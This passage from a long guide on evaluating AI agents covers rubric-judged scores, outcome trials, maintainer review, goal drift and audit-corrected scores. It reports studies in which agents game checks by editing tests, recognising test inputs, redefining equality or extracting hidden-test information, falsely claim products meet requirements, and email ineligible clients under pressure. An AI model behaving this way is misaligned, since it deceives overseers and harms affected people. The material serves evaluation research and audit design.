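Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In both subjects, the best gold score without dropout was higher than the later average with dropout, so a team that can occasionally get gold scores would probably gain more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than dropping none.

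The smaller gains are uncertain because most settings had only one run. Medicine with the 4-billion-parameter model had two runs at 50% dropout. The first averaged 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, but the second averaged 23.1%, nearly the same as without it. The seven-point gain in science is harder to dismiss, but it also rests on single runs. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, and they used the same collection of rubrics and the same weak judge as Mahmoud and colleagues, so their results aren't a fully independent confirmation of the earlier ones.

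A variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together did better in the reported comparisons, though in the 4-billion-parameter medical setting the ranking depends on which runs are compared. Evaluators can use the same idea without training a model. If four criteria restate one requirement, that requirement counts four times, so the evaluator should merge the criteria or reduce their weights.

### From written answers to agents

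Rubric omissions affect agents in the same way, because the effect comes from how the score is calculated. A rubric that rewards an agent for adding tests and documentation also rewards useless tests and inaccurate documentation unless other criteria address quality. Compound criteria are also likely to cause trouble when a judge reads a code change.

The percentages don't apply to other settings, because they come from models of at most 32 billion parameters that were trained for hundreds of steps against one judge and wrote single answers. There is less reason to expect an agent to exploit a rubric that nobody has used to train or select it.

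Agents also produce different evidence. An evaluator can run their code, which makes some judging unnecessary, but a judge may have to read many files and a long trace, whereas the programs in *EvilGenie* were short. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training with graders for long agent tasks, only audits of such graders. In one audit, 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. The agent's final report is the closest match to the training studies, and self-praise and confident claims in it could sway a judge that doesn't check them against the work.

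### Choices for an evaluator

Using judges from different model families reduces the risk that one model's preferences determine the score, but it doesn't make the judges independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Two or three judges are probably enough, and money for more would be better spent on human review. Requiring all the judges to agree before a criterion counts as met reduces wrong credits but increases wrong rejections, so the evaluator should publish the rule with the score.

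Comparing two pieces of work as wholes can reveal what the rubric leaves out. The evaluator gives both pieces and the aim of the task to a judge that hasn't seen the rubric, and asks which piece serves the aim better. The judge should compare them in both orders, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, because judges can favour whichever comes first. Its instructions should penalise length only if brevity is part of the aim. The evaluator can then report how often the judge's choice disagrees with the rubric scores, and read those cases first.

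Negative criteria need enough weight to outweigh the points a faulty answer gains. In the audit-log guide, the false version gained four points from its additions, so the penalty for a false statement has to exceed four. With a penalty of five, the correct version scores 75% and the false one 69%. But an empty page would score 31% because it contains no false statements, which is another kind of vacuous pass. HealthBench avoids this by subtracting penalties from the points earned and dividing by the positive weights alone. The correct version then scores 64%, the false one 55% and the empty page zero. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted negative criteria but haven't tested them, and no list can cover every possible fault. To detect a false statement, a judge also needs access to the relevant facts, such as the system's actual retention setting.

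People should check a random sample of the criteria that the judge credited, since any wrong credits will be among them. If they reject 15 out of 100, the true rate of wrong credits is probably between 9% and 23%. They should also read some complete pieces of work without the rubric, because checking individual verdicts can't reveal what the rubric left out. They should repeat both checks when the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi, for example, describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them.

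## Measuring whether the people concerned were served

Hidden tests, traces and judges let an evaluator examine an agent's work and conduct, but an aim usually concerns what happens to someone afterwards. In the export example, the team wants to be able to find out months later who exported which data. An evaluator can test this by making ten exports from different accounts, waiting a few weeks, and asking an auditor to work out from the log who made each one. If the auditor identifies only four, the work hasn't served the aim, whatever its adherence score. This test could also expose problems nobody wrote a check for, such as a clean-up job that deletes old entries.

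Measuring the outcome separately from the agent's conduct also tests the decisions, since a rule can be bad for the people it was supposed to help.

### A career agent and its instructions

Researchers have both kinds of evidence for a chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers. Serena Soh and others randomly assigned participants to do a four-day reflection programme either by talking with the chatbot or by filling in a static online form with nearly identical questions. They ran the trial first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited to match the US census, of whom 224 finished. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a September 2026 paper submitted to a 2027 conference, Nepal, Soh and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns and compared the chatbot's behaviour with its system prompt. Two people independently coded 200 turns, and language models that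 agreed with them well enough coded the rest.

The agent ran on GPT-4o in both studies, but the team rewrote the prompt in between. Anyone could check some of the rules by counting in the transcript, while other rules described a manner of behaving.

| Rule | Kind | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Countable | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
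| Close with the scripted ending | Countable | Both | Complied in 97–98% of sessions |
| Ask one question at a time | Countable | First | Asked several at once in 39% of turns |
| Obtain at least 15 responses per session | Countable | First | Reached 15 in 7% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or validate automatically | Manner | Second | Validated in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Manner | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

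"Validated" covers praise, approval and reassurance, including brief openers such as "Great". When those openers are not counted, the agent still validated in roughly a third of its turns. When they are counted, the rate was between 48% and 57% whether participants were exploring options, describing a barrier or typing a few words, which suggests that the praise was automatic.

The instruction to challenge participants had no visible effect. In the first study, whose prompt lacked this instruction, the agent challenged participants in 1.1% of turns. In the second study, 55% of participants never received a challenge. The human coders agreed poorly on this category (a kappa of 0.34), partly because challenges were so rare, but challenges would be rare even on a generous count.

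Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules it could be graded on, and none about manner. The second claim is too strong. Both prompts also asked for a warm or friendly tone, which the researchers didn't code, and validation fell from 84% to 52% of turns when the wording became firmer (although the participants changed too). The first claim doesn't mean that the agent reliably follows countable rules, since its compliance was poor on two of the four in the table. Even compliance with the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

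The better-supported lesson is that nobody notices when an agent breaks a rule about manner. A reply without a challenge looks like any other reply, and scripts like those Voria and colleagues ran on commits couldn't detect the omission. Nepal and colleagues suggest rewriting such rules as counts, for example "at most one affirming clause per turn", or having a second model raise one counterpoint per session. They don't promise that either change will work, and a weak counterpoint could satisfy the second. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a team using a newer one would have to repeat the audit before assuming it fails in the same ways.

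### What happened to the participants

In the larger study, people who talked to the agent ended up slightly less settled than those who filled in the form. In standardised terms, they scored lower on exploration in depth (−0.08), identification with their commitments (−0.07), making career commitments (−0.07) and making commitments in general (−0.05), and higher on career doubt (+0.04). Their sense of purpose and meaning was also lower (−0.08). These differences are all less than a fifth of a standard deviation on either usual way of standardising. Agent users scored higher on career flexibility (+0.06) and, a month later, on how broadly they were exploring careers (+0.13).

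Because the trial assigned people at random, talking to the agent instead of using the form probably caused these differences. But about a fifth of the participants dropped out, and career doubt was an exploratory outcome that the trial hadn't registered in advance, so the results need some caution. Random assignment also can't show which part of the conversation was responsible.

Nepal and colleagues looked for that part by comparing people within the agent group. Each activity directed the agent to get participants to settle on something, such as one goal or one obstacle, and the agent demanded a decision about ten times per participant. Among the 107 people with complete data, those who received more demands reported more doubt at the end, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36) after adjustment for earlier doubt, age and gender. Only this association,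 out of 32 tested, remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

However, the researchers did not assign the demands at random. The agent usually asked again when someone failed to choose, so indecisive people received more demands and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. The coefficient fell to 0.13 when the researchers left out the activity with the most demands. It was 0.10 among 51 students in the first study, an estimate too imprecise to confirm or contradict the result. No association remained at the one-month follow-up.

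Nepal and colleagues largely emphasize the repeated requests. When a participant declined to choose and the agent asked again, 55% of the exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments about half a point less firmly than others on a five-point scale. However, the number of repeated requests did not reliably predict doubt (0.12), so the repetition may not be what matters. The researchers call decision pressure a candidate explanation rather than a cause. To test it, they would have to assign some participants to an agent that asks once and accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer.

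Praise predicted none of the outcomes, although its share of the agent's turns ranged from 24% to 73% across participants. Every participant received some praise, so the study can't show what would happen without it, and small effects could have gone undetected. But on this evidence, an adherence score would have wrongly penalised the agent for praise, which had no detectable effect, and rewarded it for obtaining decisions, the only behaviour associated with a worse outcome.

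### Whom to ask, when, and against what comparison

The evaluator should ask the people the aim was meant to help. For the audit log, that means asking the auditor. The user who clicks the export button may be happy with a download that nobody can trace. Where possible, the evaluator should also measure something people do, since feelings and behaviour can differ. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in a CESifo working paper, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and also ate more dinners alone. The change in dinners makes it less likely that the conversations had only changed how people answered questions about loneliness.

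Asking people too early whether they were served can give the wrong answer. In the career trial, participants sounded more certain at the end of a session than at the start (4.32 against 4.11 on a five-point scale), and the daily surveys suggested that the programme was working in both formats. Agent users' lower scores on commitment appeared only in the survey after the programme. An evaluator who stopped measuring at the end of each session would have missed the result that led to the audit. For a log that people consult months later, even waiting a few weeks may not be long enough.

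Measuring an outcome also requires a comparison group, because people change for reasons unrelated to the feature under test. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of an intake survey for the second, and no personal information for the third. Participants' perceptions of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated use. If the researchers had tested only a personalised model, they could easily have credited those changes to personalisation.

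The choice of comparison determines what the result means. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but they were no better off in the long run than people who had only chatted casually with it. That comparison isolates the effect of the advice, whereas Fréget and colleagues' comparison with life as usual measures the effect of the whole habit. To find out whether a recorded decision is worth keeping, a team should compare the same agent with and without that decision. If it is choosing between an agent and a cheaper form, it needs the career trial's comparison.

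### Asking maintainers

For code, an evaluator can ask the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept a change and will have to read and repair it later. One reviewer made a judgement of this kind in the benchmark by Dillon and Varanasi, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done this on a larger scale.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one failed on core functionality. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average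 of 26 minutes each, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks had taken on average. The sample is tiny, and METR notes that both projects have unusually high standards.

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

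The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided the agents' results by this figure:

adjusted merge rate = share of agent patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' merge rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. By the adjusted figures, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR treats the 68% as exact, but it is based on only 47 patches, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to 81%. Over that range, the adjusted rate for the model in the example would vary from 62% to 42%. METR's error margins therefore understate the uncertainty about the size of the gap, though there is little doubt that the gap exists.

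Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or had quality problems, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. A good adherence check might catch some breaches of those standards, but it would catch few of the patches that passed every test without resolving the issue. Such patches became more common between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later Claude models had functional failures less often, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

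The conditions were unrealistic and could have pushed the result in either direction. The maintainers had no automated tests or linters to help them, and a few may have recognised the human patches. They were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and stronger models may have narrowed the gap since.

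### Merges in live projects

Counting merges on GitHub would be much cheaper than hiring maintainers, but a merge often isn't an independent judgement. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of people's. Merge rates also differ between products. Across the 33,596 pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), they ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. These rates don't provide a fair ranking of the products, since their users have different projects, tasks and habits.

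Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%, and with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had already merged, from 33% to 84%. Having tests or measurements made no detectable difference to acceptance.

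The researchers then ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement they promised, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover. The claimed gain held up in only 6 of 23 rejected changes. These may have been worse than the merged ones, but the rates aren't comparable because Qi and colleagues selected and tested the two groups differently.

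Later events, such as reverts, are also hard to interpret. A project may undo a change because it contained a fault, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that reverts can also come from a redesign or routine maintenance. An evaluator who uses reverts as an outcome measure should check the reason for each one.

### Cost, delay and noise

| | Users' reports in a randomised trial | Maintainers' judgements of patches |
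|---|---|---|
| Cost | Payments to hundreds of people, plus the time to run the trial | Paid hours from a few experts, for every new set of patches |
| Delay | Days to months | As long as the review takes |
| Main source of noise | Differences between people, which can swamp small effects | Disagreement about quality, even over patches that a project once accepted |
| What it can miss | Harm that appears later or affects other people | Problems that appear only when people use the software |

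In Akbulut and colleagues' study, payments alone came to roughly $56 per participant, or about $55,000 for the 992 who finished, based on the published rates and session lengths. The researchers aimed for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% probability of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 1,500 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Measuring each person beforehand can reduce the number considerably, because it removes much of the variation between people.

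Having maintainers review patches is usually cheaper and quicker, since one expert can judge many of them. But maintainers are predicting how well a change will serve the project. For a feature like the audit log, a team could run the auditor exercise once or twice a year and have maintainers review every release candidate.

The time developers save may be a more direct outcome than either. It used to be fairly easy to measure, but METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which complicates any measure of time per task.

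### When the outcome becomes the target

An outcome measure itself becomes a proxy once developers select or train agents on it. For example, *RLHS* (2025) trained a language model, Llama-2-7b, on satisfaction ratings given immediately after its answers in a marketplace task. The ratings rose steadily while the true benefit to the user fell and eventually became negative. The model had learned to claim falsely that products met the user's requirements, such as 8K resolution. When the ratings instead reflected simulated consequences, the model acknowledged such shortcomings and the true benefit improved substantially.

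Waiting for the consequences helps because they are harder for an agent to fake than a good impression, but outcome measures can still be gamed. If developers selected career agents for how little doubt people felt after a month, they could end up with an agent that reassures everyone, including people who are right to doubt an unsuitable plan. Selecting coding agents on merge rate would favour small, safe changes sent to projects that accept nearly everything. The people judging the outcomes may also change their standards, and METR expects that maintainers could do so as agents write more of the code.

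An evaluator can slow this down by keeping at least one outcome out of training and selection, measuring it on a random sample of the work, and changing the details each time. The auditor exercise needs these precautions as much as any hidden test does.

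## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting the score

Suppose an agent passes every check on the export feature, but the auditor can trace only four of ten exports. The agent may have written code that satisfies the checks and does little else, or it may have been unable to make logging work for large files. Perhaps nobody told it that auditors need user names, or it followed the rule early in a long session and later stopped. The rule itself may be unclear or out of date. Each cause needs a different fix, so hiding the tests won't help if the agent didn't know that auditors need user names, and a longer instruction file won't help if it can't make logging work for large files.

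### Five causes and the experiments that separate them

The evaluator should first read some of the work and confirm that the gap isn't simply a faulty check. After that, these experiments can narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or outdated decision | Ask two people separately what the decision requires here, ask its owner whether it still applies, and rerun the task with clearer wording | The readers disagree, the owner has changed course, or the new wording alone raises compliance | Rewrite or retire the decision, along with its check |
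| Missing information | Rerun the task with the missing fact in the instruction | The agent now succeeds | Record the fact where the agent will read it, or let the agent ask |
| Inability | State every requirement, then run versions with fewer of them | The agent fails with full information and does better with fewer requirements | Split the task, change the model or its tools, or give the work to a person |
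| Drift over a long task | Give a fresh agent the files as they stood just before the error | The fresh agent follows the decision | Shorten sessions, repeat the decision, and check risky actions before they happen |
| Gaming | Plant a check that contradicts the decision, and tell the agent that the decision takes priority | The agent passes the planted check | Hide or lock the checks, close the loophole, and let the agent stop and report a conflict |

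Working down the table makes sense because asking the owner of a decision takes minutes, and the test for gaming means little if the agent had good reason to think the checks overrode the decision.

Each experiment should change one thing, keep the tasks and checks the same, and include repeated runs. If a repair raises success from 50% to 80%, an evaluator needs about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap can have several causes, so the gains from separate repairs may not add up to the whole gap.

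### When the wording is the problem

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) measured how strongly agents react to the phrasing of a rule. Twelve models each played a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a supplier of toner cartridges. A note from the legal department mentioned an environmental regulation. Suppliers with the relevant certificate, ISO 14001, charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers combined three wordings of the note with four descriptions of the fine, from none to large, and ran each combination 25 times per model. They counted a run as compliant if the agent recommended a certified supplier. Across all combinations, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

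That range mixes rule-breaking with reasonable readings of a vague note. One wording said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. With no fine attached, ten models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs. Another wording, as the paper quotes it, said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, and compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. The last wording said that certification was not mandatory, so an agent that picked a cheaper supplier broke no rule. An adherence score that pools these conditions partly measures how cautious a model is when it has no clear order.

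Some models also treated a fine as the price of breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash complied in every run when the note used the word "requires", but in only 34% of runs when the note added a small fine that the company was unlikely to have to pay. With a large, likely fine, it complied in 100% again. Five models stayed at 100% with the small fine. Results for a single combination have a margin of about 10 points either way, so only large differences like these are informative. A team that records the penalty for breaking a rule next to the rule may want to test whether its own agent treats the penalty this way.

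Deadlines had the broadest effect. When the vaguer wording was combined with a small fine and an urgent request, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asks restored Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%, but the other eleven models stayed at 45% or below. A recorded decision should therefore state whether a deadline or a manager can override it. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether an agent that gave way to a manager broke the decision or interpreted it.

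Only the owner or a later record can settle whether a decision is out of date; rewording can't reveal it. Until the question is settled, the evaluator should leave the decision out of the score.

### Missing information and drift

An agent that lacks a fact and one that gradually loses track of its task can produce the same bad result. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, studied both at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contact records. The agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main comparison, 14 people qualified. A simulated manager then sent six messages asking for more recipients, without lifting any of the conditions.

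One version of the agent's prompt stated the three conditions, and the other said only that the agent helped with client communications. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions and in 13 of 15 without them. The abstract compares 13 with 2, but the 2 comes from runs with only three messages. The worst run reached 220 people. According to the abstract, 94% of them had not demonstrably consented, but the paper's own count is 131, or 60%. The share who fell outside the group of 14 is about 94%.

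The paper calls this intent drift, but what it varied was information. It also lacks one condition that the diagnosis needs:

| | No pressure | Six messages from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | No drift in 10 runs | 4 of 15 runs contacted ineligible people |
| Conditions left out | Not tested | 13 of 15 runs contacted ineligible people |

An agent without the conditions might have emailed ineligible clients even if the manager had sent nothing. If so, missing information would explain most of the 13 runs. If not, the emails resulted from the omission and the pressure together. A team that suspects two causes should run all four combinations, with each cause present or absent.

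Voroshilov also recorded the agent's searches. In every run with the six messages, under either prompt, the agent ran at least one search that dropped a condition. A check on the sent emails would miss this early sign. But a wider search isn't a violation in itself, since the agent might need it to explain to the manager why so few people qualify.

Four controls together prevented every improper email: a written purpose, a search tool limited to eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. The paper claims that each control apart from the log is sufficient alone, but it tested only the pre-email check without the written purpose and the limited search. That check blocked between 2 and 12 attempts per run, and in two runs the agent reached nobody. A written purpose was not sufficient in the main comparison, where 4 of 15 runs still went wrong. These results come mainly from one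 model and invented data, and Voroshilov, who scored the runs alone, has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

Drift in the narrower sense depends on the length of the task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Every agent tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period and under adversarial pressure. The researchers also found signs that agents start copying earlier patterns as the conversation grows. Voroshilov reports that a firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every model.

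Newer models seem harder to push off course directly. According to Voroshilov's summary, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that current models resisted the standard pressure but inherited the drift of weaker agents when they continued from those agents' records.

Falling compliance over a session, as when the career chatbot increasingly ignored its length limit, may be a sign of drift, but later steps may also be harder. The fresh agent in the experiment should therefore start at the same step, with the same files and decisions, but without the earlier conversation, which could pass the drift on. If it makes the same mistake, the length of the session probably isn't the cause.

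### When the agent can't do the work

TiGanEval's comparison of full and partial instructions can show that an agent fails even with all the information, but not which requirement is too much. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) investigated this by adding requirements to a task while keeping its purpose the same. Agents had to build the server for a blogging site with 19 operations. The simplest version specified only a web framework. Harder versions also prescribed a database, a layered code structure, and an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between program objects and database tables. Every version used the same 291 behavioural tests, and separate scripts checked whether the code followed the structural rules.

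Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the tests in the simplest version. On average, they lost 30 percentage points between that version and the fully specified one. Most of the loss came from programs that didn't work, rather than from agents ignoring rules because there were too many. The researchers set a run's score to zero if it broke a structural rule, but without that penalty the average drop was still 28 points. In 194 failed runs by one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model judge attributed 71% to logic errors and only 1% to breaking a structural rule.

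In the study, prescribing the PostgreSQL database lowered the pass rate by about 19 points, and prescribing the layered structure lowered it by 9. Adding an ORM to a prescribed database made little difference. This suggests that the number of rules matters less than the work each one creates, since an agent that has to use a real database has more to build and can make more mistakes. A team that sees the same pattern would gain little from repeating its rules, but it could give the agent a working database layer or have it build and test that layer first.

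The agent's software can also matter. GPT-5-mini lost 28 points with a minimal set of tools and 14 with a fuller one, although Qwen3-Coder-Next did slightly worse with the fuller set. The models are no longer current, so the percentages are probably out of date. Comparing scores with and without the rule checks is still useful because it distinguishes program failures from rule violations.

### Testing for gaming

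A gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, such as SpecBench's, can come from either gaming or inability. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that ambiguity by using tests that no correct solution can pass. A language model altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, so that they contradicted the task descriptions. The alteration either changes one expected result (*one-off*) or adds a test that contradicts an existing one (*conflicting*). An agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes.

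GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests or wrote code that recognised the test inputs. Others counted calls so that the same input could produce different answers, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Lack of ability was probably not the main reason for the cheating, because agents cheated more often on the altered versions of easier tasks.

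The conflicting tasks are better evidence of gaming. An agent could assume that a single odd test corrects the description, but no sensible reading satisfies two tests with opposite requirements. In the export example, a planted test could require that exports of internal reports leave no entry in the audit log, while the decision requires an entry for every export.

The wording of the instructions affected the results, sometimes greatly. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the rate partly reflected how they choose between contradictory orders. The strictest told them to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%,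 and misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining 54%.

Newer models also vary widely in how often they cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240. The rate also depends on the set-up. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off programming tasks from ImpossibleBench.

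Ozer and Nti then added a note saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs with this note. However, the researchers added this condition after seeing the main results. The note also forbade agents to fit their code to the bad test, so it's unclear whether the models needed the priority explained or simply obeyed the ban. In 97% of the earlier cheating runs, two model judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning.

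The agent's report to the user helps separate the two explanations. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never clearly explained it. An agent that reports the conflict may have followed the wrong instruction, but the team can correct the result, whereas leaving the conflict out produces a false pass that looks like a true one.

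Zhong and colleagues also tested repairs. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to accept unexpected inputs. But agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still recognise the test inputs. Letting agents stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and slightly lowered its performance on the original tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. If an agent learned its shortcuts in training, the developers also have to fix the reward, and Rubric Dropout only slows the damage.

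### How the counting rule changes the headline

When an evaluator finds cheating, the score depends on how the evaluator counts it. Suppose 100 runs contain 60 honest passes, 20 honest failures and 20 passes by cheating. The score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 75% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating.

The difference can be far larger on a less familiar scale. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR published three results:

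| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts can also bias the estimate, because cheating isn't spread randomly across tasks. Here, discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

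It is usually right for an adherence score to count cheating as failure, because the team wants to know whether the agent did the work as asked. Only a rerun with the loophole closed can show what the agent could have done without cheating. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them may change the overall score even if the model stays the same.

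### Correcting the score with an audit

Finding and repairing causes can take weeks, and a team may have to choose an agent before then. It can correct the existing scores by having people check a random sample of passes and fails against the aim:

corrected score = P × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × g

Here *P* is the share of runs that passed, *f* is the share of audited passes that were false, and *g* is the share of audited fails that were false. All three shares should exclude runs to which no check applied.

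The following figures are invented. Two agents each complete 500 runs. The auditors check 100 random passes from each agent and every fail.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 460 of 500 (92%) | 440 of 500 (88%) |
| False passes in the audit | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| False fails in the audit | 4 of 40 | 3 of 60 |
| Corrected score | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| 95% interval for these 500 runs | 73% to 85% | 81% to 88% |

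Agent A's corrected score is 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.790, and Agent B's is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.842. Agent A led by 4 points before the correction and trails by about 5 after it.

The correction has to use each agent's own error rates. If the evaluator applied the average false-pass rate of 10% to both agents, Agent A would still lead, by 83.6% to 79.8%. The ranking reverses once the correction accounts for Agent A's higher false-pass rate.

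Since the auditors checked every fail, the uncertainty about these 500 runs comes from the passes they didn't check. The standard error is approximately

P × √(f(1 − f) ÷ n) × √((M − n) ÷ (M − 1))

where *n* is the number of audited passes and *M* the number of all passes. This gives 2.9 points for Agent A and 1.7 for Agent B, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. The standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, so Agent B's lead of 5.2 points has an interval from −1.4 to 11.8. Agent B is probably better, but the audit hasn't established it. For a prediction about new tasks of the same kind, the interval widens to about −3 to 13, because the 500 tasks are themselves a sample.

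The uncorrected scores would have looked more conclusive. Treated as ordinary samples, they put Agent A 4 points ahead, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.7. More runs would narrow that interval without removing the false passes, so the evaluator would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

### How many runs to audit

The size of the audit depends on the decision it has to support. To estimate one agent's corrected score to within a margin *m*, with every fail checked, the evaluator needs roughly

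n₀ = (1.96 × P ÷ m)² × f(1 − f)

n = n₀ ÷ (1 + n₀ ÷ M)

For Agent A, a margin of 5 points requires about 120 audited passes, and a margin of 3 points about 230. The formula requires a guess at *f*, which you can get from a pilot of about 30 passes.

Comparing two agents takes more work. If the false-pass rates stayed at 15% and 5%, the evaluator would need to audit about 140 passes per agent to bring the interval for the difference just above zero. But rates vary from sample to sample, so an 80% chance of a clear result would require auditing about 220 per agent, nearly half of all the passes. When the corrected scores are close, choosing on other grounds may take less work.

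If audits find no false passes, the standard error formula wrongly gives zero. After 100 clean audits, the actual false-pass rate could still plausibly be 3%.

The auditors' mistakes also limit the correction. If they miss a third of the false passes, Agent A's sample contains about 22 rather than the 15 they found, and the agent's corrected score drops to roughly 72%. Auditors should see the aim as well as the check, and they shouldn't know which agent produced the work. A second person can independently audit part of the sample to show roughly how often auditors disagree. The sample must also be random, because auditing only suspicious passes would exaggerate the false-pass rate. If the 500 runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks, the uncertainty is larger than the value these formulas give.

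### What a report should state

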